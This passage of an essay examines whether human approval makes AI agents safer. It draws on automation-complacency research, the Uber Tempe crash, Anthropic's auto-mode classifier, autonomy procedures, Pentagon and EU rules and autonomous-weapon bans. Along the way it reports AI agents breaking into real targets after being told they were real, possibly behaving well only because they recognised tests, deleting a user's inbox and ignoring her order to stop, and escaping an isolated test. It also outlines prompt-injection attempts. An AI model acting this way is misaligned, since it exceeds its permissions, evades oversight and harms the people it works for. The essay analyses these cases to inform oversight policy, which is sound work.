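It is also unclear whether the agents knew that their targets were real. Anthropic's models had been told they were in a simulation, so they may have broken in by mistake rather than in defiance of a limit. That explanation is weaker for Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. According to Kumari, AISI found that the model continued even after it repeatedly received information that its targets were real people with no part in the test. It often acknowledged that it might cause harm, and often still reasoned that the targets were simulated.

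Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). One explanation is better training, which may lower e from one model to the next even as capability rises. The other is that the newer models could tell they were being tested. If so, a company could measure a low e on its test copy and still not know what the same agent would do on the live system.

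## Whether human approval prevents harm

The agents in the 2026 tests did not need human approval for their actions. Requiring approval makes an agent less autonomous, but it makes the agent safer only if the person who approves its actions catches the harmful ones.

To catch a harmful command, an employee has to examine it, recognise the harm and refuse. The share she catches is therefore

q = P(examines) × P(recognises, if she examines) × P(refuses, if she recognises).

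Suppose the person approving an AI's commands properly examines 60% of the harmful ones, recognises the harm in 60% of those, and refuses 90% of the ones she recognises. Because these rates multiply, she stops only about 32% of the harmful commands. Her colleagues may also take more risks because they believe somebody is checking.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Psychologists studied this problem long before AI agents existed. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examined what happens to industrial plant operators and pilots once machines do most of the work. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can, then depend on the same operators for the rest. The operators mostly watch, and take over when something goes wrong. Bainbridge gave several reasons why people do this badly.

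1. Skills fade without practice, so an operator who has spent years watching may be as clumsy as a beginner.
2. She usually takes over when something is already wrong, which calls for more skill than normal running does.
3. She doesn't know the current state of the process. People who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it.
4. She stops paying attention. Even a highly motivated person can't effectively watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour.

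An administrator who supervises the database agent would face the same difficulties. If the agent asks at 3 a.m. for permission to drop a table, she hasn't seen the 200 commands that led to the request. Making her write a reason for each approval may not help much. Managers had long made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

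Her most serious objection was that companies install a computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person, and then ask a person to check those decisions. She called the checking "an impossible task". That description is too strong for many of the database agent's jobs, because checking work can be much easier than doing it. An administrator who couldn't have written a faster query can still confirm that it returns the same rows as the old one. The objection holds where no such check exists. The oil-field engineers, for example, had no independent source to compare with their system's answers.

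Later researchers distinguished two ways supervision fails. *Automation complacency* is poor monitoring of a system that usually works, as when an employee approves an agent's command without examining it. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's answer over other evidence, including one's own judgement. An employee with this bias reads the command, has doubts, and approves it anyway because the agent is usually right. The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado may have shown automation bias when they accepted the computer's classification, although they had only about a minute and little else to go on.

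The US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) summarises the research on complacency among people who monitor automated systems. Researchers have found it in simulated industrial monitoring, air traffic control and aviation crashes. It is milder in simple tasks, and people are worse at noticing failures when a system seldom fails.

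A supervisor can therefore catch a smaller share of an agent's errors as the agent improves. Suppose the database agent makes ten serious errors a year and an employee catches 60% of them, so four take effect. If a new model makes only five errors but the employee now catches 20%, four still take effect. The two changes may not cancel exactly, but a company that counts only the model's errors will overestimate how much safer it has become.

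### The Uber test car

The NTSB reviewed this research because of a death in Tempe, Arizona. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An Uber employee in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looked down towards her phone. |
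| 5.6 | The car's system detected the pedestrian, but it never classified her correctly or predicted her path. |
| 3.9 | The car came out of a curve. An attentive driver scanning the road could now have seen her. |
| About 2 | Full braking could still just have stopped the car in time. |
| About 1 | The operator looked up. |
| 0.02 | The operator began to steer away. |

The operator's phone streamed a television show throughout the trip, and she spent nearly a third of the time looking down towards it. She had already completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Her long experience of the route may be a better explanation than Bainbridge's half-hour limit, which doesn't fit because the show was already playing when the trip began.

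The NTSB named her failure to monitor the car as the probable cause, but Uber had removed most of the safeguards that could have compensated for it. It had turned off Volvo's automatic emergency braking. Uber's own system would brake in an emergency only if braking could prevent the crash altogether, and otherwise left the response to the operator. About five months earlier, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, even though Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in less than a year.

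The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond and would probably have avoided the Uber crash or reduced its force, so the crash is poor evidence that human supervision can't work. Uber had a supervisor in the car, but the supervisor wasn't watching the road. The company later put a second person back in each car, installed cameras that raise an alert when the driver looks away, and left Volvo's automatic braking switched on, which can help even if both people are looking elsewhere.

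### What people approve

An approval prompt, the message that asks a user to allow an action, blocks the action until someone responds, but a user whose attention has wandered can approve it without reading. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used the coding agent in a test environment. They knew the study was evaluating them but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

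If an employee caught 13.6% of errors instead of the 80% assumed in the worked calculation, approval would save the company $136,000 a year on the live system instead of $800,000. The true rate could well be higher for engineers protecting their own employer's data, because the testers had nothing to lose. Anthropic also had a motive to find that people review badly, since it was about to stop showing most of these prompts by default. Low stakes are a weaker explanation for the decline over a session, because the stakes were equally low throughout.

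Anthropic adds that its users approve 97% of permission prompts. This does not by itself show that they review carelessly, because if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9%. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they are willing to disagree with it, although some may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach.

People did much better in a smaller experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond its job, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action blocked 59.6% of those seven actions.

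Several things could explain the gap between 13.6% and 59.6%. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money, whereas a programmer often sees only a line of code. More than a third of the actions were also unwanted, so people had little time to get used to approving routine ones. Yan also counted any action beyond the request, harmful or not. Thirty of the 34 participants let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, probably because they didn't mind, but only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

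Yan also tested whether fewer prompts would make people more careful. Another group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but approved 67% of the unwanted actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that saw every prompt. The groups aren't fully comparable, because participants' own rules determined which prompts they saw and some participants joined later without random assignment. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that fewer prompts alone make people more careful.

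Even a careful reviewer can check the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They ran tests and inspected its output, but didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a great deal. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar similarly found developers treating test results as a guarantee that code was correct. An employee might run the database agent's clean-up script on a sample, see no error messages and approve the script. She would have to compare the merged customers' addresses to discover that the script had combined the records of two different people.

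*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not its effect on the files, so users didn't have enough information to judge it (some reports involved both problems). For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but the script may contain any code. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they don't measure how often review works.

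How much people must check also depends on the agent, and not just on its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. A company that compared only their accuracy would not see that one needs about a third more checking.

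### A program as the approver

Anthropic's auto mode replaces most human approvals with a classifier, a second AI model that reviews each risky action and can block it. In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89.0%), more than six times as many as the testers did. The testers caught only six that the classifier allowed, so using both would have raised the catch rate to 89.6%.

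An agent in auto mode is more autonomous than one that waits for its user's approval and, if these results hold in ordinary work, also safer. That counts against the claim that removing human approval always adds much danger. But the protection comes from the added classifier, and an agent with neither a person nor a classifier to stop it would have run all 1,053 commands.

The evidence from ordinary work is more limited. Anthropic examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged and found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, and they may prefer manual approval for riskier work.

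Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that in an earlier test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. In most of the misses that engineers examined, it had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. The classifier is also a Claude model, so it may share the agent's blind spots. A human approver usually reads the agent's explanations, but Anthropic hides them from the classifier so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision.

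Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. This will help only if they read much more carefully than the testers did.

### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people use the company's models. It drew on data from Claude Code and from the company's API, which other firms use to build the models into their own products.

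New users of Claude Code, with fewer than 50 sessions, let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that users still supervise the agent as they gain experience, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each action.

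The figures fit this explanation but also fit others, some of which Anthropic acknowledges. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval by default, so some users may just have been changing a setting they disliked. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more guidance. Not every interruption was a caught error, either. About a third supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The study doesn't count the errors that users missed, so we can't calculate q from it.

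On the API, humans were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. A person can easily approve a one-line edit, but approving every step becomes impractical when an agent is writing a compiler. Both percentages are upper bounds, because the AI model that classified the calls sometimes labeled them as involving a human when none was involved.

The agent does some of the supervising itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. This helps when the agent detects its own uncertainty, but if the database agent mistakes two customers for the same person, it has no reason to ask.

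Anthropic also had Claude score 998,481 tool calls from 1 to 10 on how independently the agent was acting and, separately, on how serious the consequences would be if something went wrong. Anthropic grouped similar actions and averaged their scores.

| Kind of action | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring the health of a computer system | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
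| Releasing bug fixes to live web applications | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| Hiding code that steals access keys | 8.0 | 6.0 |

The scores for autonomy and risk measure different things. An agent that checks on a server every few minutes works almost alone but can do little damage. One that fetches medical records at a user's request has little independence, but it handles data that could hurt people if it leaked. Actions that scored high on both were rare, and Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest actions were security tests.

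This doesn't show that autonomy is harmless. The risk score corresponds to L in the formula for expected loss, the harm an error does. It leaves out the error rate p and the catch rate q, which removing approval would change most directly. If unsupervised monitoring agents made twice as many errors as supervised ones, their risk score would still be 1.1. People may also keep close control of medical records because a mistake would be serious. To learn what autonomy adds, researchers would have to compare the same kind of action with and without approval.

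The scores are also rough. Claude assigned them using general judgement rather than fixed criteria for each level, and Anthropic sells the agents that its model was rating. Claude rated each call in isolation, so it could miss harm from several steps that look harmless separately. It also couldn't distinguish real trades from simulated ones. Still, the study shows that many highly autonomous agents do jobs in which a mistake would matter little, so requiring approval for all of them would often protect nobody.

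### Approving each step and being able to intervene

Anthropic argues that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and advises governments not to require human approval of every action. Approving and intervening roughly correspond to the approver and observer roles in Feng and colleagues' levels of autonomy. When an agent needs approval, its command doesn't run while the person overseeing it is asleep. When that person can only intervene, the command runs unless they stop it.

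To intervene successfully, a person supervising an agent has to notice the problem in time and have a control that works. Yan recounts that a safety researcher told an agent to confirm with her before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox without doing so and continued after she told it to stop. She had noticed the problem, but her only control was to give the agent another instruction.

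Anthropic's advice has a weakness that Bainbridge identified decades earlier. Users who stop approving actions and watch for trouble instead take on a job that people do badly, especially when trouble is rare. Uber's operator had a steering wheel and a brake, and could have intervened. Because people are poor monitors, Bainbridge recommended automatic alarms for rare events and automatic systems that fail in obvious ways. Anthropic similarly recommends better monitoring tools, and concedes that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before release. Its advice also suits its business, since an agent that interrupts less is easier to sell.

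As with Scharre's weapons, intervention can limit damage that builds up gradually, but not damage done all at once. For failures that take only seconds, Bainbridge thought designers needed a reliable automatic response. If they couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they shouldn't build the system.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that inspecting only the finished work isn't a good substitute either, because people can't reliably catch an agent's errors from its output alone and need to supervise it while it works. Supervision can also begin earlier. Dhanorkar found that developers set limits in advance and plan the work with the agent, as well as watching it and reviewing the results. Instead of approving 400 separate merges, an employee could approve one rule that the agent may merge customer records only if the names, addresses and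 birth dates all match. This works only if the agent keeps to the rule. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, recommends keeping such boundaries in place when the agent changes its plan. It also found that how closely people monitor an agent depends on their time, fatigue and trust, so a company can't assume that they will notice a change of plan.

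The employee could also review only the actions that nobody can undo. Only 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible. If the same were true of the database agent's 10,000 actions a year, she would have 80 to approve, or one or two a week. Reviewing each for ten minutes would take about 13 hours a year, compared with 167 hours to review every action for one minute. None of these experiments tested approval prompts that rare, so nobody knows how many dangerous commands she would catch.

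## What safety engineering should limit

Engineers can make an agent safer by limiting how independently it acts, what it can reach, how capable it is, or the ways it goes wrong. If a company limited all four as strictly as possible, the agent would do almost nothing. Which limits to choose depends on which harms each one prevents, how much useful work it blocks, whether anyone can check that it is effective, and whether it will stay effective with a better model.

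| What to limit | Harms it prevents | Useful work it costs | Can anyone verify it? | With a more capable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence (a person approves actions) | Harms that the approver recognises and wants to prevent | Staff time and speed | Logs show who clicked "approve", but not whether she understood the command. | There is more to check, and the errors are rarer and harder to spot. |
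| Access | Any harm that needs something out of reach | Jobs that need the missing access | Yes for a single permission. It is harder for indirect routes through other programs or people. | It holds unless the agent can get round it, and every gap matters more. |
| Capability | Harms that need skills the model lacks, whoever is using it | Every difficult job, including harmless ones | Only partly, because tests can miss abilities. | The limit has to rule out the better model, so there is pressure to drop it. |
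| Failure modes | Faults that engineers have found and repaired | Very little, and repairs often make the agent more useful | Only for faults that someone has thought to test | Old repairs may stop working and new faults may appear. |

A limit on access is usually the easiest to verify. An engineer can log in with the database agent's account, try to delete a dummy record and see whether the database blocks the deletion. One attempt is strong evidence because the database applies the same rule every time. A model may respond differently each time, so she needs many tests to show that she has repaired a fault. After n independent tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence). To show that the agent confuses customers with the same name in fewer than one merge in 1,000, she would need about 3,000 merges without a mistake, and those would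 test for only that one fault.

Sienicki and Sienicki describe the effect of better models as a gap between two quantities:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t).

C_AI is the ability of AI systems to do things with serious consequences, and C_control is the combined ability of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, monitor and interrupt those systems. The gap between them widens whenever capability grows faster than control. Neither quantity has an agreed scale, and a widening gap may still leave people with enough control, so a company can't use the formula to determine whether it is safe. But the formula helps explain how an unchanged limit can weaken, as happened when AISI gave newer models the same open internet access as older ones. A company that gives its agent a better model every four months but reviews its permissions once a year runs the same risk.

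### Which limit suits which harm

Suppose the database agent makes an honest error and merges two customers who share a name. If the database keeps the original records for a month where the agent can't change them, staff can undo the merge, as well as mistakes that nobody predicted. Limiting the agent's access in this way is the best general protection against honest errors, but repairing a fault is better if the fault is common and engineers know about it. If shared names cause six of the agent's ten serious errors a year, making it also compare birth dates could prevent most of those six without taking up an employee's time.

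An outsider who fails to hijack the agent through a comment field may try again. Engineers can train the model to ignore planted instructions, but even if each attempt has only a 0.4% chance of success, an attacker who makes 500 independent attempts has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. A weaker model wouldn't help much, because copying a customer list into an email takes little skill. An employee who approves outgoing messages would have to notice the list every time. Here too the best protection is to limit access, so that an agent that reads customers' comments either can't see the whole list or can't send it anywhere.

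A user who intends harm would approve the agent's actions, so the developer has to limit what the model can do or who can use it. Toh and Jain propose three tiers of access. Anyone could use deliberately limited models for learning, researchers and businesses would register to use more capable ones, and only vetted organisations could use the most capable. A model's tier would be the highest indicated by any of four criteria: its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, or its intended use and safety record. A developer therefore couldn't release a highly capable model to everyone by calling it a teaching aid.

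Toh and Jain would not let developers publish the weights of the most capable models, and they also want a ceiling on capability that would apply even to vetted users. Vetting blocks less useful work than a low ceiling, because trusted users can still do legitimate work with a powerful model. But if a trusted user turns out to be a criminal or somebody steals the weights, vetting fails and only the ceiling still helps.

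A system that pursues an unwanted goal may behave well when it expects to be checked, so engineers may miss the fault. An employee may also approve a harmful step because the agent gave a convincing reason for it. A limit on access doesn't depend on the system's honesty, so it is the best choice for a system that can't get round it. A much more capable system might get round it, as OpenAI's agents did when they got out of an isolated test. If engineers have no good reason to think that containment will hold, they should limit capability by not running the system.

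When people gradually hand decisions over to an agent, its independence needs limits, but requiring approval for each command is the wrong kind. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people who delegate decisions needn't lose control for good if they keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system and institutions that can change the arrangement. The company could reserve some decisions for its staff, such as which customers to stop serving, and have them run the database without the agent for one week a year. This would take up about 2% of the agent's working time and directly test whether the staff could still do without the agent.

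### A procedure for setting an agent's autonomy

Zheng and colleagues offer a procedure for deciding how much autonomy to allow an agent whose capability is already known. It starts from the highest level the agent could handle and works down until the risk is acceptable. Their example is the ExxonMobil agent that finds and repairs gaps in drilling data.

1. **Rate the capability of the whole system.** The agent as a whole rates C4, although each sub-agent rates only C3. It falls short of C5 because it doesn't continuously monitor itself and adapt.
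2. **Find the highest autonomy level this capability allows.** For C4 the maximum is A4, at which people set goals and limits but don't approve individual actions.
3. **Ask whether the risk at that level is acceptable.** Reviewers consider how much harm the agent could do, whether anyone could reverse its actions, who would be accountable and which safeguards are in place. At A4 the agent could reload data on its own and corrupt other processes that depend on it. Zheng and colleagues say the company isn't prepared to accept this on a platform its operations rely on, so the answer is no.
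4. **Move down a level and ask again.** At A3, a supervisor monitors the results, approves consequential actions and can step in. The agent's results can be compared with the source data, each sub-agent usually works for only three or four steps, and staff can reverse repairs. The answer is yes, so the agent runs at A3.
5. **If no level is acceptable, redesign the system.** If the risk had been too high even at A1, where the agent acts only when a person calls on it for a single task, the company should not have deployed it in that form.

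The company can repeat the last steps as conditions change. It might start the agent at A2, move it up to A3 once staff have reliable ways to undo mistakes, and move it back down if conditions get worse.

The procedure is useful because it makes a company justify the autonomy it allows instead of granting whatever the model can handle. But much of the protection at A3 comes from other limits. The agent's tools receive the identity of the person who made the request, software limits how many times the agent can repeat a loop, and nobody can alter the record of its actions. Without such controls, little would stop an A3 agent from behaving like an A4 agent.

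Some of Zheng and colleagues' reasoning is questionable. They count repairs as reversible, but they also warn that a bad repair can introduce errors nobody notices, and staff can't reverse an error they don't know about. Their link between capability and maximum autonomy is also too strict for simple programs. A scheduled script that deletes old log entries would rate C1 at most, so it could run only when a person started it, even though a simple program with narrow access can be predictable enough to run unattended.

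A company that applies the steps mechanically may also reduce autonomy when reducing access would be better. Suppose the drilling agent wrote its repairs to a separate copy, and a program replaced the live data only after comparing the copy with the original sensor readings. A bad repair would then be much less likely to affect anything else, and A4 might be acceptable. The procedure allows for this because reviewers consider safeguards at the third step, but they have to think of the safeguard before they move the agent to a lower autonomy level.

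### What the Pentagon limits

Governments must make similar choices for many systems at once. For weapons, the main American rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It covers both autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that a person has selected.

The Pentagon forbids neither kind. Its directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a commander can do this by deciding where, when and why to use a weapon, without anyone having to approve each strike. Scharre points out in notes for the think tank CNAS (2023) that the directive's 2023 revision kept this wording, which has been central to the American position at the United Nations.

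Many of the other requirements limit what a weapon can affect or how it can fail. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator before continuing. The military must test it under realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. Operators must be able to understand its controls and switch off its functions. The directive's stated aim is to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended attacks. Testing mainly reduces the probability, and the limits on time and area reduce the consequences.

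Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military uses them. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, missions or targets can require a new review, which helps the rules keep up as weapons become more capable. But weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against fast or massed attacks are exempt if an operator supervises them and they target objects rather than people. Patriot's automatic mode would probably qualify, although a battery in this mode shot down the F-18 in 2003. The exemption makes sense because waiting for approval could get the defenders killed, but it removes senior review where operators have very little time to correct a mistake.

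Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover cyber operations, so it doesn't apply to an agent built to break into an enemy's networks. According to Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, the directive also binds only the Department of Defense, not the CIA, the police or border control.

The department also has difficulty checking whether its projects follow its broader rules on responsible AI, which the directive applies to weapons. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten military AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of them didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use. The Pentagon has more than 300 such projects, and some of the ten were at an early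 stage, so the survey can't show how common the problem is. More worryingly, the office responsible for these rules had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

The directive may soon change, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days from June to update it, though no new version seems to have been published. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a republished Bloomberg report, says the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April. The new doctrine describes future systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it, and suggests that the speed of future wars may require complete autonomy. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is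 always involved in critical operational decisions.

For software, the Pentagon has chosen different limits. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction that took effect in September 2026. Developers must treat all AI-generated code as unverified, and a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to safety or security. Developers also can't give non-public information to an AI tool unless the tool is approved and runs on the department's own systems. So the Pentagon limits AI's independence where a coding error could be serious, and its access to non-public data in all software development.

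An AI system's change to safety-critical code needs a person's approval, while an autonomous weapon that has passed its reviews may strike without approval. Time helps explain this difference, which seems backwards if we consider only how bad a mistake could be. A programmer can spend a day reading a change before anyone uses it, whereas an incoming missile may leave an operator only a minute to respond. This time pressure doesn't justify removing the need for approval from weapons that attack slowly or choose when to strike.

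### What the European Union limits

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. These systems include AI that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, reject its output and stop it. The necessary oversight depends on the risk, the context and the system's autonomy.

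The database agent would probably not be high-risk while it only archived orders, but it could become high-risk if the company let it decide which customers may pay by instalments. Even then, Article 14 wouldn't generally require an employee to approve every decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Two competent people normally have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, although police and border authorities can be exempt.

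The EU chose human oversight to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Someone unfairly refused a job, for example, may need a person who can overrule the machine. Article 14 also requires that overseers be made aware of automation bias, but awareness won't necessarily overcome it. An inspector can also check that a system has a stop button much more easily than whether its operator would press it in time. Besides oversight, the Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure under Article 15.

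These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in July that an amending law had postponed them. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

### Whether to forbid full autonomy

Neither the Pentagon nor the EU forbids autonomy in general, and some critics think they should go further. Mitchell and colleagues think nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, wants a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which he called "morally repugnant", according to NDTV. Others would permit full autonomy within enforced limits, as the Pentagon does with weapons.

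One large advantage of a ban is that nobody has to keep deciding how much autonomy is safe. People tend to loosen limits that get in their way, and the organisation that judges whether a weapon is safe may also be the one that wants to use it. Vague wording makes limits easier to loosen. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for missing a chance to clarify ambiguities in its directive, which still doesn't specify how much human judgement is "appropriate".

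Supporters of a ban have to assume that people can agree on what to ban and check that others comply. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) thinks that the existing American definitions need only an update, but there is still no internationally agreed definition of an autonomous weapon. Checking compliance is even harder than agreeing on a definition. Scharre's two hypothetical drones could have the same sensors, missiles and software and differ in a single setting, so an inspector examining them on the ground might not be able to tell which one strikes without human approval.

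Supporters must also assume that humans would really make the decisions reserved for them, and that the disadvantages of giving up full autonomy would be acceptable. For weapons, those disadvantages depend partly on whether rivals give up full autonomy too. For software, a general ban would forbid some nearly harmless uses, such as a database agent that writes and runs its own code on a sealed test copy.

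People who would allow autonomy within limits avoid this drawback, but they have to assume that the limits will hold, that somebody will check them and that the worst outcome within them is tolerable. The 2026 tests cast doubt on whether limits will hold for very capable agents, and the GAO's findings cast doubt on whether anyone will check them at the Pentagon. They must also assume that no one is wronged when a machine makes the decision, which is hard to accept when a weapon kills a person.

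People oppose full autonomy for different reasons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that Anthropic, in its dispute with the Pentagon, refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. According to NDTV, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers the technology not yet reliable enough. Making the weapons reliable would remove that objection but not Guterres's moral one.

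Where the objection is about safety, the answer depends largely on the damage that would follow if the limits failed. Suppose letting an agent work without approval saves a company $50,000 a year, and an escape from its limits would cost $1 million. Ignoring other losses, the company gains on average if the chance of an escape is below 5% a year. If an escape would cost $1 billion, the chance must be below 1 in 20,000. By the 3/n rule, the company would need about 60,000 years of combined operation without an escape to show this from experience alone, and a new model could make that experience out of date. So for harms on this scale, anyone who wants to permit full autonomy needs a convincing explanation of why the limits would hold.
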